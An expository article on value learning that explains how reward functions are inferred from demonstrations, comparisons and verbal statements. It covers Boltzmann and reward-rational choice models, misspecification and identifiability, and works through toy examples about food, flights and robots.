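# Cross-checking values inferred from demonstrations, comparisons and verbal statements

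## How values are inferred from feedback, and why one would compare the results

Value learning is a field of artificial intelligence research in which researchers try to infer what people want, so that nobody has to write the goal down in full. The evidence can be what a person does, which of two options they pick, or what they say. Companies that train chatbots depend on a version of value learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect human judgements of a chatbot's answers and train it towards the answers people seem to want. Researchers have mostly studied each kind of evidence separately, but different kinds sometimes support different conclusions about what a person wants.

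Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast, the healthy option, but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from language may conclude with great confidence that Alice prefers toast, while one that learns from past choices may conclude just as confidently that she prefers cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that at least one of the programs must be wrong, despite its confidence. Alice may have said "toast" only to impress her friends, in which case the first program was wrong to take her at her word. Or she may want to eat better but give in at weak moments, in which case the second program was wrong to treat every slice of cake as a considered choice. The paper leaves open which explanation is true.

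In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 new pairs. One agent received only the person's choices, and another only the written instructions. Using Claude Opus 4.5, the agent given choices correctly predicted 74% of the choices people later made for themselves, and the agent given instructions predicted 71%. Despite their similar accuracy, the two agents predicted different choices in 25% of cases (28% when the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4). Each pair had only two lotteries, so whenever the agents disagreed, one of them was wrong about what the person would choose.

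### Reward functions and the evidence for them

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, meaning the situations someone passes through and what they do in each. For example, Alice might walk into a café, read the menu, order cake and eat it. A reward function gives each trajectory a number for how much the person wants it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) defines the reward function this way, and it formally represents a person's values.

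In a second example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant must book Alice one of four flights, at toy prices: 1 dollar for 9 hours in the air, 2 dollars for 5 hours, 6 dollars for 2 hours, or 9 dollars for 1 hour. Alice has said she wants the shortest flight. The matching reward function subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 points per hour, so the one-hour flight scores −18 and the nine-hour flight −82. But in the past she usually preferred cheaper flights, which suggests a reward function that subtracts 9 points per dollar and 1 per hour. With that function, the one-hour flight scores −82 and the nine-hour flight −18.

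Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the term feedback type for any kind of interaction in which a human conveys information about their preferences. Three types matter most here, and a commuter could supply all of them:

- In a demonstration, the person does the thing. The commuter drives home along the coast road while the car records the route.
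- In a comparison, the person sees two options and picks one. The navigation screen offers two routes and the commuter taps the second.
- In a verbal statement, the person describes what they want in words: "I'd rather stay off the motorway."

Each of these feedback types leaves much about a person's values undetermined. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a paper on learning from several feedback types at once, point out that demonstrations constrain the reward function only along the behaviour the person showed, and that a comparison ranks two options without settling trade-offs beyond them. The commuter's drive along the coast, for example, doesn't show how she feels about ferries. Collecting more than one feedback type can help because one may fill the gaps left by another. But two types can also differ simply because they give information about different preferences.

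### Why every inference needs a human model

Reward inference means working backwards from feedback to the reward function that would explain it. This requires a human model, which is a rule that predicts what a person does, picks or says from what they want. If Alice keeps eating cake for lunch, a model in which people mostly do what they want implies that she wants cake, while one in which people often give in to temptation also allows that she wants toast. Watching her eat cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same lunches.

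Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. For any behaviour and any reward function, some human model connects the two. The one-line proof uses a human model that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is, so every reward function fits. Alice's lunches are therefore equally compatible with her wanting cake and going after it, hating cake and reliably acting against her own wishes, or having no wishes and eating cake anyway.

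The last two explanations sound contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe an explanation, and by that measure the contrived explanations are among the simplest. A believable account of a human, including her particular weaknesses, takes a longer program. Reversing both what the person wants and how she acts on it produces the opposite reward function and barely lengthens the program. So some assumptions about the person have to come from outside the observations. Asking Alice what she wants does not remove this need, because her answers are also behavior that has to be interpreted.

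I don't want to overstate this, because people read one another's wishes every day and often agree about who is acting against their own interests.

Armstrong and Mindermann take that agreement as a sign that humans already share the required kind of assumptions. The difficulty is writing them down correctly.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) show how a more realistic assumption about human choice can change which values a program infers. Their first example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's behaviour very well and still misidentify what the person values. To address this, they build temptation into the human model through hyperbolic discounting, in which delay shrinks the value of a reward steeply at first and then more slowly. The simplest version divides a reward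 by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. Then 100 dollars today beats 110 dollars tomorrow (100 against 55), but 110 dollars in 31 days beats 100 dollars in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). On day 30, the person switches and takes the 100 dollars.

The researchers applied this human model to a simulated diner who ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. A human model without temptation led to the opposite conclusion and could explain the café visit only as random error. A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, and it depends on how much random error one expects beforehand. Still, the inferred preference reversed when the researchers changed only the human model.

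Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed human model and how the person produces feedback. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect some misspecification in practically every application, because a complete human model would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. It therefore matters whether a small error in the human model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward function.

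The error from using a wrong model of human behavior can be large, and more data can make it worse. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. Their first human model assumes sensible planning plus some random error. A sensible planner would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of delay it is nearly certain under this model that the person does not care about the task. When the person finishes it on the ninth day, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because under this model only a lot of random error could produce the whole sequence. A second human model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never produces that false certainty.

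### The Boltzmann model

The most widely used human model is Boltzmann choice, in which an option's probability rises exponentially with its reward. For two options A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the formula is:

P(the person picks A) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))]

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the better option. Suppose that A is better than B by 1 point and β = 2. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β · r(A)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), which is about 0.88, so the person picks A about 88 times in 100. With β = 1 the probability would be about 0.73, and with β = 5 it would be about 0.993.

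The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so a careful person with a mild preference can make the same choices as a careless person with a strong one. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, researchers cannot estimate β unless they already know a reward function.

One can derive the formula by assuming that the person sees each option's value with some random error and picks whichever looks best. Mistakes would then average out over many choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that standard practice fixes β at a single value, and so treats every departure from the person's reward function as such noise when it may be a systematic bias.

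Alice's lunches show how that leads to confident error. With β again at 2, one cake lunch has a probability of 0.88 if cake beats toast by 1 point and 0.12 if toast beats cake by 1 point, a ratio of about 7.4 to 1. If the lunches are independent, ten of them in a row bring the ratio to roughly 485 million to 1 in favour of cake. But if Alice gave in to the same temptation each time, the formula counts one repeated mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence. Other designers might treat her one remark as a choice of toast over cake and set β at 5, because they think people generally mean what they say. They would get 148 to 1 in favour of toast, and both calculations would be correct given their models of human behaviour.

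### What a comparison might reveal

Inferred values cannot be checked directly, because human values, as Steinhardt and Evans put it, "are never directly observed". By contrast, someone who trains a program to recognise cats can check its answers against photographs that people have labelled. It is also not enough to check whether the inferred reward function predicts behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that wrongly infers that this person loves boring tasks will still predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days.

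If Alice has one set of values, and the human models for her words and her lunch choices are both right, then the values inferred from each should be compatible. Comparing feedback types is appealing because one can check this without observing her values directly.

Disagreement between feedback types can reveal a faulty human model, as it seems to in Alice's case, but it can also come from the way researchers translate a person's words into something measurable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities, such as being factual, mattered to them in an AI system's answers, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. When the researchers measured the qualities through features of the text, people's stated priorities did not match their ratings. But when they analysed the same people and ratings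 using other participants' impressions of each language model, people who prioritised a quality did favour answers from the models that others saw as strong on it.

The lottery experiment gives a rough idea of how far to trust agreement between the two agents as a check on inferred values, at least for predicting choices. Each problem had two options, so the figures Ellis and Huang report for Claude imply that both agents were right in about 60% of cases and both wrong in about 15%. When they agreed, they were therefore right about 80% of the time, more often than either was overall. But both agents ran on the same language model, which matched 65% of people's choices with no information about the person, so some of their agreement must have come from the model's defaults rather than from what the person had chosen or written.

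## One choice model for every kind of feedback

To compare what Alice's lunches imply with what her words imply, a researcher needs a human model that covers both. Jeon and colleagues proposed one in 2020, called reward-rational implicit choice. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and they assume that people tend to pick options that lead to what they want. The choice is often implicit, meaning that nobody laid the options out and the person may not have thought of it as a choice. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so switching it off is evidence that they would rather it stopped where it is than finished what it was doing.

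*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to model demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections.

### From feedback to a reward function

The designer of a value-learning program first has to decide which options the person was choosing from, called the choice set. When a navigation screen offers two routes, the choice set is those two routes. With an off button, the choice set is implicit and the designer has to supply it. The natural guess is that the person could press the button or do nothing. Jeon and colleagues see a trade-off in using implicit choice sets. Such sets let a designer learn from choices among more options than anyone could list, but the designer may get the set wrong and infer the wrong values.

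Next, the designer needs a way to score the options. A reward function scores trajectories, not sentences or button presses, so the designer assumes a map, called the grounding, from each option to the trajectories it stands for. Pressing the off button stands for whatever the robot did up to that moment, followed by standing still for the remaining time. The sentence "Avoid the rug" stands for all the trajectories that stay off the rug, and designers usually treat each of these as equally likely.

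Each option c now has a score R(c), which is the average reward of the trajectories it stands for. The Boltzmann formula then extends from two options to any number:

P(the person picks c) = exp(β · R(c)) / [the sum of exp(β · R(c′)) over every option c′ in the choice set]

Finally, the program uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's reward function from their choice. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the person's choice under that function, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Reward functions that made the choice likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

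Only the choice set, the grounding and β change from one feedback type to another. Jeon and colleagues propose these choice sets and groundings, among others:

| Feedback type | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The chosen trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory shown |
| Verbal instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | All trajectories consistent with the words, each equally likely |
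| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching off | Press the button, or do nothing | The trajectory so far and then standing still, or the robot's full planned trajectory |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | All past human behaviour that would have led to that state, each equally likely |

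Punishment stands for what the person expected the robot to do because, in experiments, people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations. The state of a room counts as feedback because people made it that way. For example, if a shortcut leads across a carpet and the carpet is pristine, people have probably been walking round it on purpose.

The sum in the formula has two terms for a comparison, but for a demonstration it has one term for every trajectory the person could have produced. For example, a commuter who passes 20 junctions with three exits each has about 3.5 billion possible routes. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) give this as one reason the framework is often hard to use in practice.

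A common workaround, which Larian and colleagues use, is to treat each action as its own choice. At every junction the driver compares three exits, scoring each by the total reward of the best route that continues from it. This needs only 60 terms for the whole drive, but it changes the human model slightly, because the driver now makes separate errors at each junction rather than comparing whole routes. Brown and colleagues instead assume only that the person prefers the demonstration to anything the learning program has done itself. Their version can also use rankings and examples of what not to do, neither of which fits the original formula.

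The choice set also affects how much one piece of feedback can reveal. Larian and colleagues compared types of feedback in a small simulated environment. With five pieces of each type, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible reward functions, because each one implies that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range, since they can rank trajectories that nobody would demonstrate.

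### What the person could have said instead

For language, the choice set contains the other things the person could have said, so a program can infer more from a sentence than its literal meaning. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys this instruction, but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so.

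A toy example shows how the formula produces this inference. Suppose the robot can walk round a pond, wade through it or stay put. One candidate reward function gives 1 point for walking round, the other gives 1 point for staying put, and both give 0 for anything else. Taken literally, "Do not go into the water" stands for an equal chance of walking round or staying put, so it scores 0.5 under both reward functions and gives the robot no reason to prefer one over the other.

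Now suppose the person could also have said "Stay where you are", which scores 0 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. With β = 2, someone who wants the robot to walk round says "Do not go into the water" with probability exp(1) / [exp(1) + exp(0)], or 0.73. Someone who wants it to stay put says it with probability exp(1) / [exp(1) + exp(2)], or 0.27. If the program began with even odds, it now assigns a probability of 0.73 to the robot being meant to walk round.

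Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what speakers mean from what they chose to say and what they left unsaid. For example, "I ate some of the cookies" usually conveys that some are left, because a speaker who had eaten them all could have said "all". Jeon and colleagues note that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard mathematical account of pragmatic reasoning.

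The inference can disappear if the designer changes the list of alternatives. Suppose the designer adds "Walk round the pond" to the robot example, and it scores 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Both kinds of speaker then say "Do not go into the water" with probability 0.24, so the statement gives the program no evidence about which reward function the speaker has.

Researchers often write these alternatives by hand, which makes the models hard to apply to open-ended conversation. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, had language models propose them instead. In three case studies, the language models reliably produced suitable alternatives. They were worse at judging those alternatives by formal measures than at giving intuitive judgements, so scoring may be the hardest part to automate.

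### Instructions and descriptions

People also say what matters to them without asking for a particular action, as when Alice says she cares about healthy food. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats such a statement as a choice of features and a number for how good they are, and grounds this choice in the situations and actions that have those features. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, look more closely at when people describe their values and when they give instructions.

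The setting is a mushroom-picking trip. The nine kinds of mushroom differ in colour and texture, and a mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features. A guide who knows these values can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". A literal listener who hears the instruction takes that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A literal listener who hears the description discards every reward function that gives blue a different value, then uses the remaining ones to choose in any patch of mushrooms.

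This gives a way to score a description, which stands for the choices a literal listener would make after hearing it. The guide tends to say whatever would earn that listener the most reward. A pragmatic listener then infers the guide's reward function from the guide's words, as in the pond example.

The best thing for the guide to say depends on how many patches the listener will visit, which Sumers and colleagues call the horizon. An instruction works well for a single patch that the guide can see, but a description is more useful when the listener will go on to patches that nobody has seen yet.

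To test this, the researchers asked people to advise imaginary tourists. After exclusions, 99 participants had given 2,772 pieces of advice. They favoured instructions when a tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist was visiting more. A literal listener using their advice would have earned an average of 0.79 points per choice in future patches. Two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon would have earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that also inferred each participant's horizon would have earned 0.94.

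The human model was still wrong to assume that guides care only about the tourist's reward. Such a guide would sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. Participants regularly chose the true description even when the exaggeration would have helped the tourist more. The error was harmless in this case, but a listener that expected honesty could have inferred more from the same words.

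Assuming the wrong horizon can lead a listener to infer the wrong values. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated guides who thought only about the patch in front of them and listeners who assumed that the guides were thinking further ahead. These listeners overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener. A program could make the same mistake with Alice's remark about toast. If she was only ordering today's lunch and the program took the remark as a general description of her tastes, it would wrongly conclude that the remark conflicted with her past lunches.

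### Combining several feedback types

Once every type of feedback has a probability under each reward function, a program can combine them by multiplying. For n pieces of feedback, c₁ to cₙ, and a reward function r, the formula is:

P(all the feedback | r) = P₁(c₁ | r) × P₂(c₂ | r) × … × Pₙ(cₙ | r)

Each factor is the Boltzmann formula with its own choice set, grounding and β. The program then applies Bayes' rule to the product as it would to a single choice.

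This is convenient, but it relies on three assumptions. First, one reward function lies behind everything the person does, picks and says. Second, the pieces of feedback are conditionally independent given that reward function. If we already knew what Alice wants, learning what she ate on Monday would not help us predict what she eats on Tuesday or says on Wednesday. Her ten cake lunches in the earlier example break this assumption if the same temptation lay behind all of them. Third, the designer has the right choice set, grounding and β for every type of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is particularly harmful.

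Suppose Alice has chosen cake over toast at three lunches but has said once that she wants toast. To apply the formula to this conflicting evidence, consider two candidate reward functions, one that gives cake 1 point and toast 0, and one that gives toast 1 point and cake 0. They start out equally likely, and β is 2 for both lunches and words. The program treats her remark as a choice between saying "I want toast" and "I want cake", and grounds each sentence to eating the food it names.

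As before, each cake lunch multiplies the odds in favour of cake by e², and the remark now divides them by the same factor. The final odds are e⁶ / e² = e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the program assigns a 98% probability to the reward function in which Alice prefers cake. Under that reward function, however, she had only a 12% chance of making the remark, so the program is in effect treating it as a random error.

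Nobody could tell this from the 98%. Two cake lunches with no remark would also give odds of e⁴. So would 30 cake lunches and 28 separate remarks in favour of toast, even though the probability of 28 such slips by someone who prefers cake is about 10⁻²⁶. Rescaling in Bayes' rule keeps only the ratio between the candidates, so it hides how badly both explain the evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that when a faulty human model causes the conflict, multiplying probabilities is likely to produce "garbage after normalization".

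The result also depends on how the designer weighs words against actions. If β is 5 for Alice's remark and still 2 for her lunches, the probability the program assigns to her preferring cake falls to 73%. If β is 7 for the remark, the program assigns a 73% probability to her preferring toast.

### When the type of feedback is also a choice

Jeon and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume conditional independence when the designer controls the questions, for example by asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later. The assumption fails when people can choose what kind of feedback to give. If a robot has only an off button, pressing it shows that the person preferred stopping to carrying on. If the person could also have taken hold of the robot and steered it, pressing the button suggests that steering would not have been good enough.

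Jeon and colleagues call this choice of feedback type a meta-choice and model it with the same Boltzmann formula. The options are now the feedback types, and each type's score is the average reward of the trajectories the person would bring about by using it. A separate coefficient, β₀, sets how reliably the person picks the best type. The program multiplies the probability of the type by the probability of the particular feedback within that type.

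In a test of this idea, a simulated person supervised a robot in a grid with a goal and some lava. The person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so switching off was the better choice. In another, correcting the path was better. A program that took into account the meta-choice, meaning which kind of feedback the person chose to give, learned more in both layouts. When the person switched the robot off, the program became more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected the path despite having an off button, the program learned how much reaching the goal mattered. It also made better decisions in new layouts, and its advantage grew as β₀ increased.

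The benefit depends on the person having weighed one type of feedback against another. When the simulated person picked a type at random but the program assumed a deliberate choice, its inferences were far off and its decisions were worse. If the person chose with at least moderate care, setting β₀ somewhat wrong barely affected those inferences. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the assumption of deliberate choice for people who seem bad at choosing between types. They also point out that someone might avoid a type of feedback because it takes more effort.

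Meta-choice only applies to feedback people give on purpose. Alice's lunches don't qualify, because she eats them for her own sake and not to inform a program. Her remark might qualify, if she knew an assistant was listening and she had other ways to tell it what she wanted.

### Do people choose this way?

Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that people are far from rational and unbiased, and that a realistic human model would have to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice can only judge whether someone else did it well. A doctor may assess an AI system's advice more carefully than the average user of a phone assistant. The same person may also give different feedback once they get tired or learn how the system works. A fixed β for each type of feedback doesn't capture these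 differences between people or changes over time. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that researchers use simple models mainly because they make learning tractable.

Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the Boltzmann formula. Suppose an observer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. With two options 1 point apart and β = 2, for example, the average shortfall is 0.12 points. With more options, many patterns of mistakes could produce the same average. The Boltzmann formula describes the pattern with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds no further assumptions about the person. Jeon and colleagues connect this to the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and knowledge settle for an option that is good enough.

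*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) disputes that the formula captures such limits. A perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know exactly how good every option is, because the chance of each mistake depends on how bad it would be. I think the two positions are compatible. The entropy argument shows what to assume when we know almost nothing about a person's mistakes, but it is not evidence that real mistakes follow the pattern.

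*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* also shows why the formula is hard to give up. If an observer assumes only that a person gradually learns to choose well, the observer can in general work out which action the person prefers in each situation, but not how the other actions rank. Under the Boltzmann formula, mistakes give information about that ranking, because the person makes serious ones less often than minor ones.

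The formula also fixes the odds between any two options regardless of what else is available, which matters most for demonstrations. Put a second, identical slice of cake on the counter, and the formula raises Alice's chance of choosing cake over toast from 88% to 94%, though her wishes haven't changed. The choice set for a demonstration is full of near-identical trajectories, so the same thing can happen on a large scale. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a two-stage model in which the person first picks the features they want and then picks among the trajectories that have them. In experiments, this model captured human feedback better than the standard formula.

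Defenders of the framework can reply that Bayes' rule works with any likelihood, not just the Boltzmann formula. A likelihood is a rule that gives the probability of the feedback under each reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a simple alternative in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. With two options, no single choice can then shift the odds by more than a factor of 19, however large β is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses resource-rational models, in which people make the best use of limited time and attention. Horter and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but vary β from one judgement to the next, lowering it when a language model classifies the person's answer as influenced by a cognitive bias.

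A designer might want a different likelihood for ratings, for example. The grounding for ratings in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* maps every rating of a trajectory to the trajectory itself. With this grounding, the Boltzmann formula would make a 2 and a 9 equally likely whatever the person wanted. The MAVRL system of Baur and colleagues instead assumes that people have cut-off points between one rating and the next, so better trajectories tend to get higher ratings.

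I find this reply convincing as a defence of combining evidence with Bayes' rule, but not of reward-rational choice in the strict sense, since Jeon and colleagues build the Boltzmann formula into their definition. The designer also still has to decide which likelihood is right, and that choice can determine the answer. Suppose that at 70% of lunches Alice gives in to temptation and eats cake regardless of which food she prefers, and that she follows the Boltzmann formula at the rest. Each cake lunch then multiplies the odds that she prefers cake by only 1.3 instead of 7.4. With the same three lunches and the same remark, the program now assigns a 77% probability to her preferring toast. Her four pieces of feedback don't show whether the 70% figure is right.

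## When two inferred reward functions can be said to disagree

Suppose one program infers from Alice's lunches that cake is worth 1 point and toast 0, while another infers from her comparisons that cake is worth 30 points and toast 20. The two sets of numbers differ, but both imply that she prefers cake. A difference between two inferred reward functions is evidence of a faulty human model only if the functions imply different preferences.

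### Different numbers, same preferences

Boltzmann choice probabilities depend only on β times the differences in score, so adding a constant to every option's score doesn't change them. Multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change them either, if β is divided by the same number.

Potential-based shaping is harder to spot, because it moves reward around within a trajectory. Programs usually learn a reward for each step and add up the steps. In one step the person takes action a in state s, arrives in state s′ and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). Later steps usually count for less, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Shaping turns one reward function R₁ into another, R₂:

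R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ can be any number for each state, except that it must be 0 for a state that ends the trajectory. A state's potential is added to the person's reward when they arrive and subtracted when they leave, and the two cancel after discounting.

An example with three states shows the effect. Alice starts on the street and finishes at her desk. She can walk straight there and eat a sandwich, or stop at the café on the way. The café has a potential of 10, the other two states have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9.

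| | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Street to café | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Café to desk | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Street to desk | 4 | 4 |
| Total for the trip via the café | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Total for the direct trip | 4 | 4 |

Under R₁ all the reward for the café trip comes at the end of the visit, and under R₂ it comes on arrival. The totals are identical, so no observation of complete trips could tell R₁ from R₂. Someone who looked only at the individual steps might still think the two programs had found different things that Alice cares about. If the street had a potential of 2, both totals would fall by 2 and her preference would stay the same.

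Unlike adding a constant to every trajectory's total, adding one to every step can change which trajectory is preferred. Subtracting 10 from each step of R₁ gives the café trip a score of −10 and the direct trip −6, which reverses the preference. Preferences are guaranteed to stay the same only if all trajectories have the same length or never end.

### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

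Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function each feedback type fails to detect. They assumed unlimited feedback and a correct human model, so the ambiguity they describe is what remains under the best possible conditions. These are four of their results:

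| Feedback | Human model | Changes that the feedback cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that include unfinished trajectories | Boltzmann | Any change to the reward for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories | Boltzmann | Shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and any change to steps nobody can reach |
| Demonstrations | Boltzmann | All shaping, any change to steps nobody can reach, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
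| Demonstrations | The person always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same best actions in the states the person visits |

Ambiguity increases down the table. If one kind of feedback cannot distinguish two reward functions, no kind below it can either, though a kind above it might.

Comparisons of unfinished trajectories come first because shaping no longer cancels when a trajectory stops halfway. Alice could be asked to choose between a trip that stops at the café door and one that reaches her desk. R₁ scores these 0 and 4, and R₂ scores them 9 and 4, so her choices would show which is right. This works only if she judges the unfinished trip by the reward so far. If R₁ is right but she also counts the cake she is about to eat, she will value the unfinished trip at 9, and the program will infer R₂. Her two feedback types would then lead to different step rewards because of an error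 in the human model that does not harm predictions about complete trips.

The third row includes a change that matters when outcomes are random. Suppose the café has cake on half of all days. One reward function gives 10 points for finding cake and 0 for finding none, while another gives 5 points either way. Alice has to decide whether to go before she knows if there is cake, and a visit averages 5 points under both reward functions, so her demonstrations fit both equally well. If the café starts stocking cake every day, a visit will be worth 10 points under the first and 5 under the second. If she can get a sandwich worth 7 points elsewhere, the café is then the better choice under the first and the sandwich is better under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from demonstrations in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another where actions have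 different effects.

A person who makes Boltzmann errors reveals more about her preferences than one who makes none, because the frequency of her errors shows how large the gap between two options is as well as which one she prefers. If Alice always takes cake over toast and toast over nothing, we can't tell from those choices whether she would give up toast for a coin flip between cake and nothing. As the researchers point out, this advantage depends heavily on her errors following the Boltzmann formula.

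How much ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes ambiguity as a foundational challenge for both inverse reinforcement learning and the economics of inferring preferences from behaviour. It also reports that Google Maps inferred the route preferences of drivers and other travellers from 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A system that recommends routes only has to rank them correctly, so it can tolerate any ambiguity that does not change the ranking.

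In the first three rows of the table, the remaining ambiguity does not change the ranking of behaviours as long as the environment stays the same. So with enough feedback and the right human models, Alice's demonstrations and comparisons should lead to the same conclusion about which behaviour she prefers. In his doctoral thesis, Joar Skalse (2025) treats ambiguity as a separate problem from misspecification, because several reward functions can fit a person's behaviour even when the human model is perfect.

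### When no reward function fits both

Feedback is limited, so many reward functions usually fit it, including some that rank behaviours differently. A program may report only one of them, and its default settings can largely determine which. Suppose F₁ and F₂ are the sets of reward functions that fit two types of feedback, given the human model assumed for each. The two types are in real conflict when F₁ and F₂ do not overlap.

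The four flights from earlier make this concrete. They cost 1 dollar for 9 hours, 2 dollars for 5 hours, 6 dollars for 2 hours and 9 dollars for 1 hour. Suppose Alice's reward function subtracts 1 point per dollar and w points per hour, so that w is what saving an hour is worth to her in dollars. Suppose also that she makes no errors. Each piece of feedback then limits w:

| Feedback | Values of w that fit |
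|---|---|
| Demonstration: she books the 2-dollar flight | 0.25 to 1.33 |
| Comparison: she picks the 6-dollar flight over the 1-dollar flight | 0.71 or more |
| Verbal statement: "I want the shortest flight", taken to mean that the 9-dollar flight is best | 3 or more |

The comparison implies that the 6-dollar flight costs her no more in total than the 1-dollar flight, so 6 + 2w ≤ 1 + 9w, which gives w ≥ 5/7.

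A program given only the booking might report w = 0.5 and recommend the 2-dollar flight. Another given only the comparison might report w = 5 and recommend the 9-dollar flight. They disagree about what to book, but the feedback does not conflict, because w = 1 fits both. Alice's verbal statement is compatible with her comparison but conflicts with her booking, because the booking implies w < 1.33 and the statement implies w > 3. At least one assumption must then be wrong. It could be the grounding, since she may have meant the shortest flight at a reasonable price.

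Three complications arise outside toy examples. If ties are possible, a reward function that scores everything equally fits any choice, so researchers have to exclude it to find any conflict. When a reward function involves several trade-offs, each pair of three feedback types can have a reward function that fits both, even if none fits all three. And the Boltzmann model gives every choice some probability under every reward function, so researchers need a statistical test to decide when a fit is too poor to accept.

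Larian and colleagues study sets like these for reward functions that, like Alice's, are weighted sums of features. They measure ambiguity as the share of possible weightings that fit the feedback. They prove that the advantage of comparisons in their simulation with unlimited feedback holds more generally. If the feedback contains no errors, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

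The proof first shows that separate comparisons could establish everything a demonstration implies about other trajectories from the same start. Comparisons can also rank two trajectories that are both worse than the best one. If an hour is really worth 0.80 dollars to Alice, her booking narrows w to between 0.25 and 1.33, while comparing all six pairs of flights narrows it to between 0.71 and 1.

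The proof for corrections depends on which trajectories the designer lets people compare. A correction improves on a trajectory from the same starting point, whereas Larian and colleagues let comparisons rank any two trajectories, including ones that start in different places. If drivers using a navigation screen could only compare two routes from their current position, comparisons would lose this advantage over corrections. The researchers also have to assume that at least one such ranking does not already follow from the other feedback.

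Comparisons can require a lot of feedback before they leave less ambiguity than demonstrations. In the simulation, demonstrations still left less ambiguity with 20 pieces of feedback, although comparisons left almost as little by 15. Even error-free comparisons do not settle choices with random outcomes, like the coin flip between cake and nothing. Larian and colleagues ran their main experiments in environments where each action has a fixed result.

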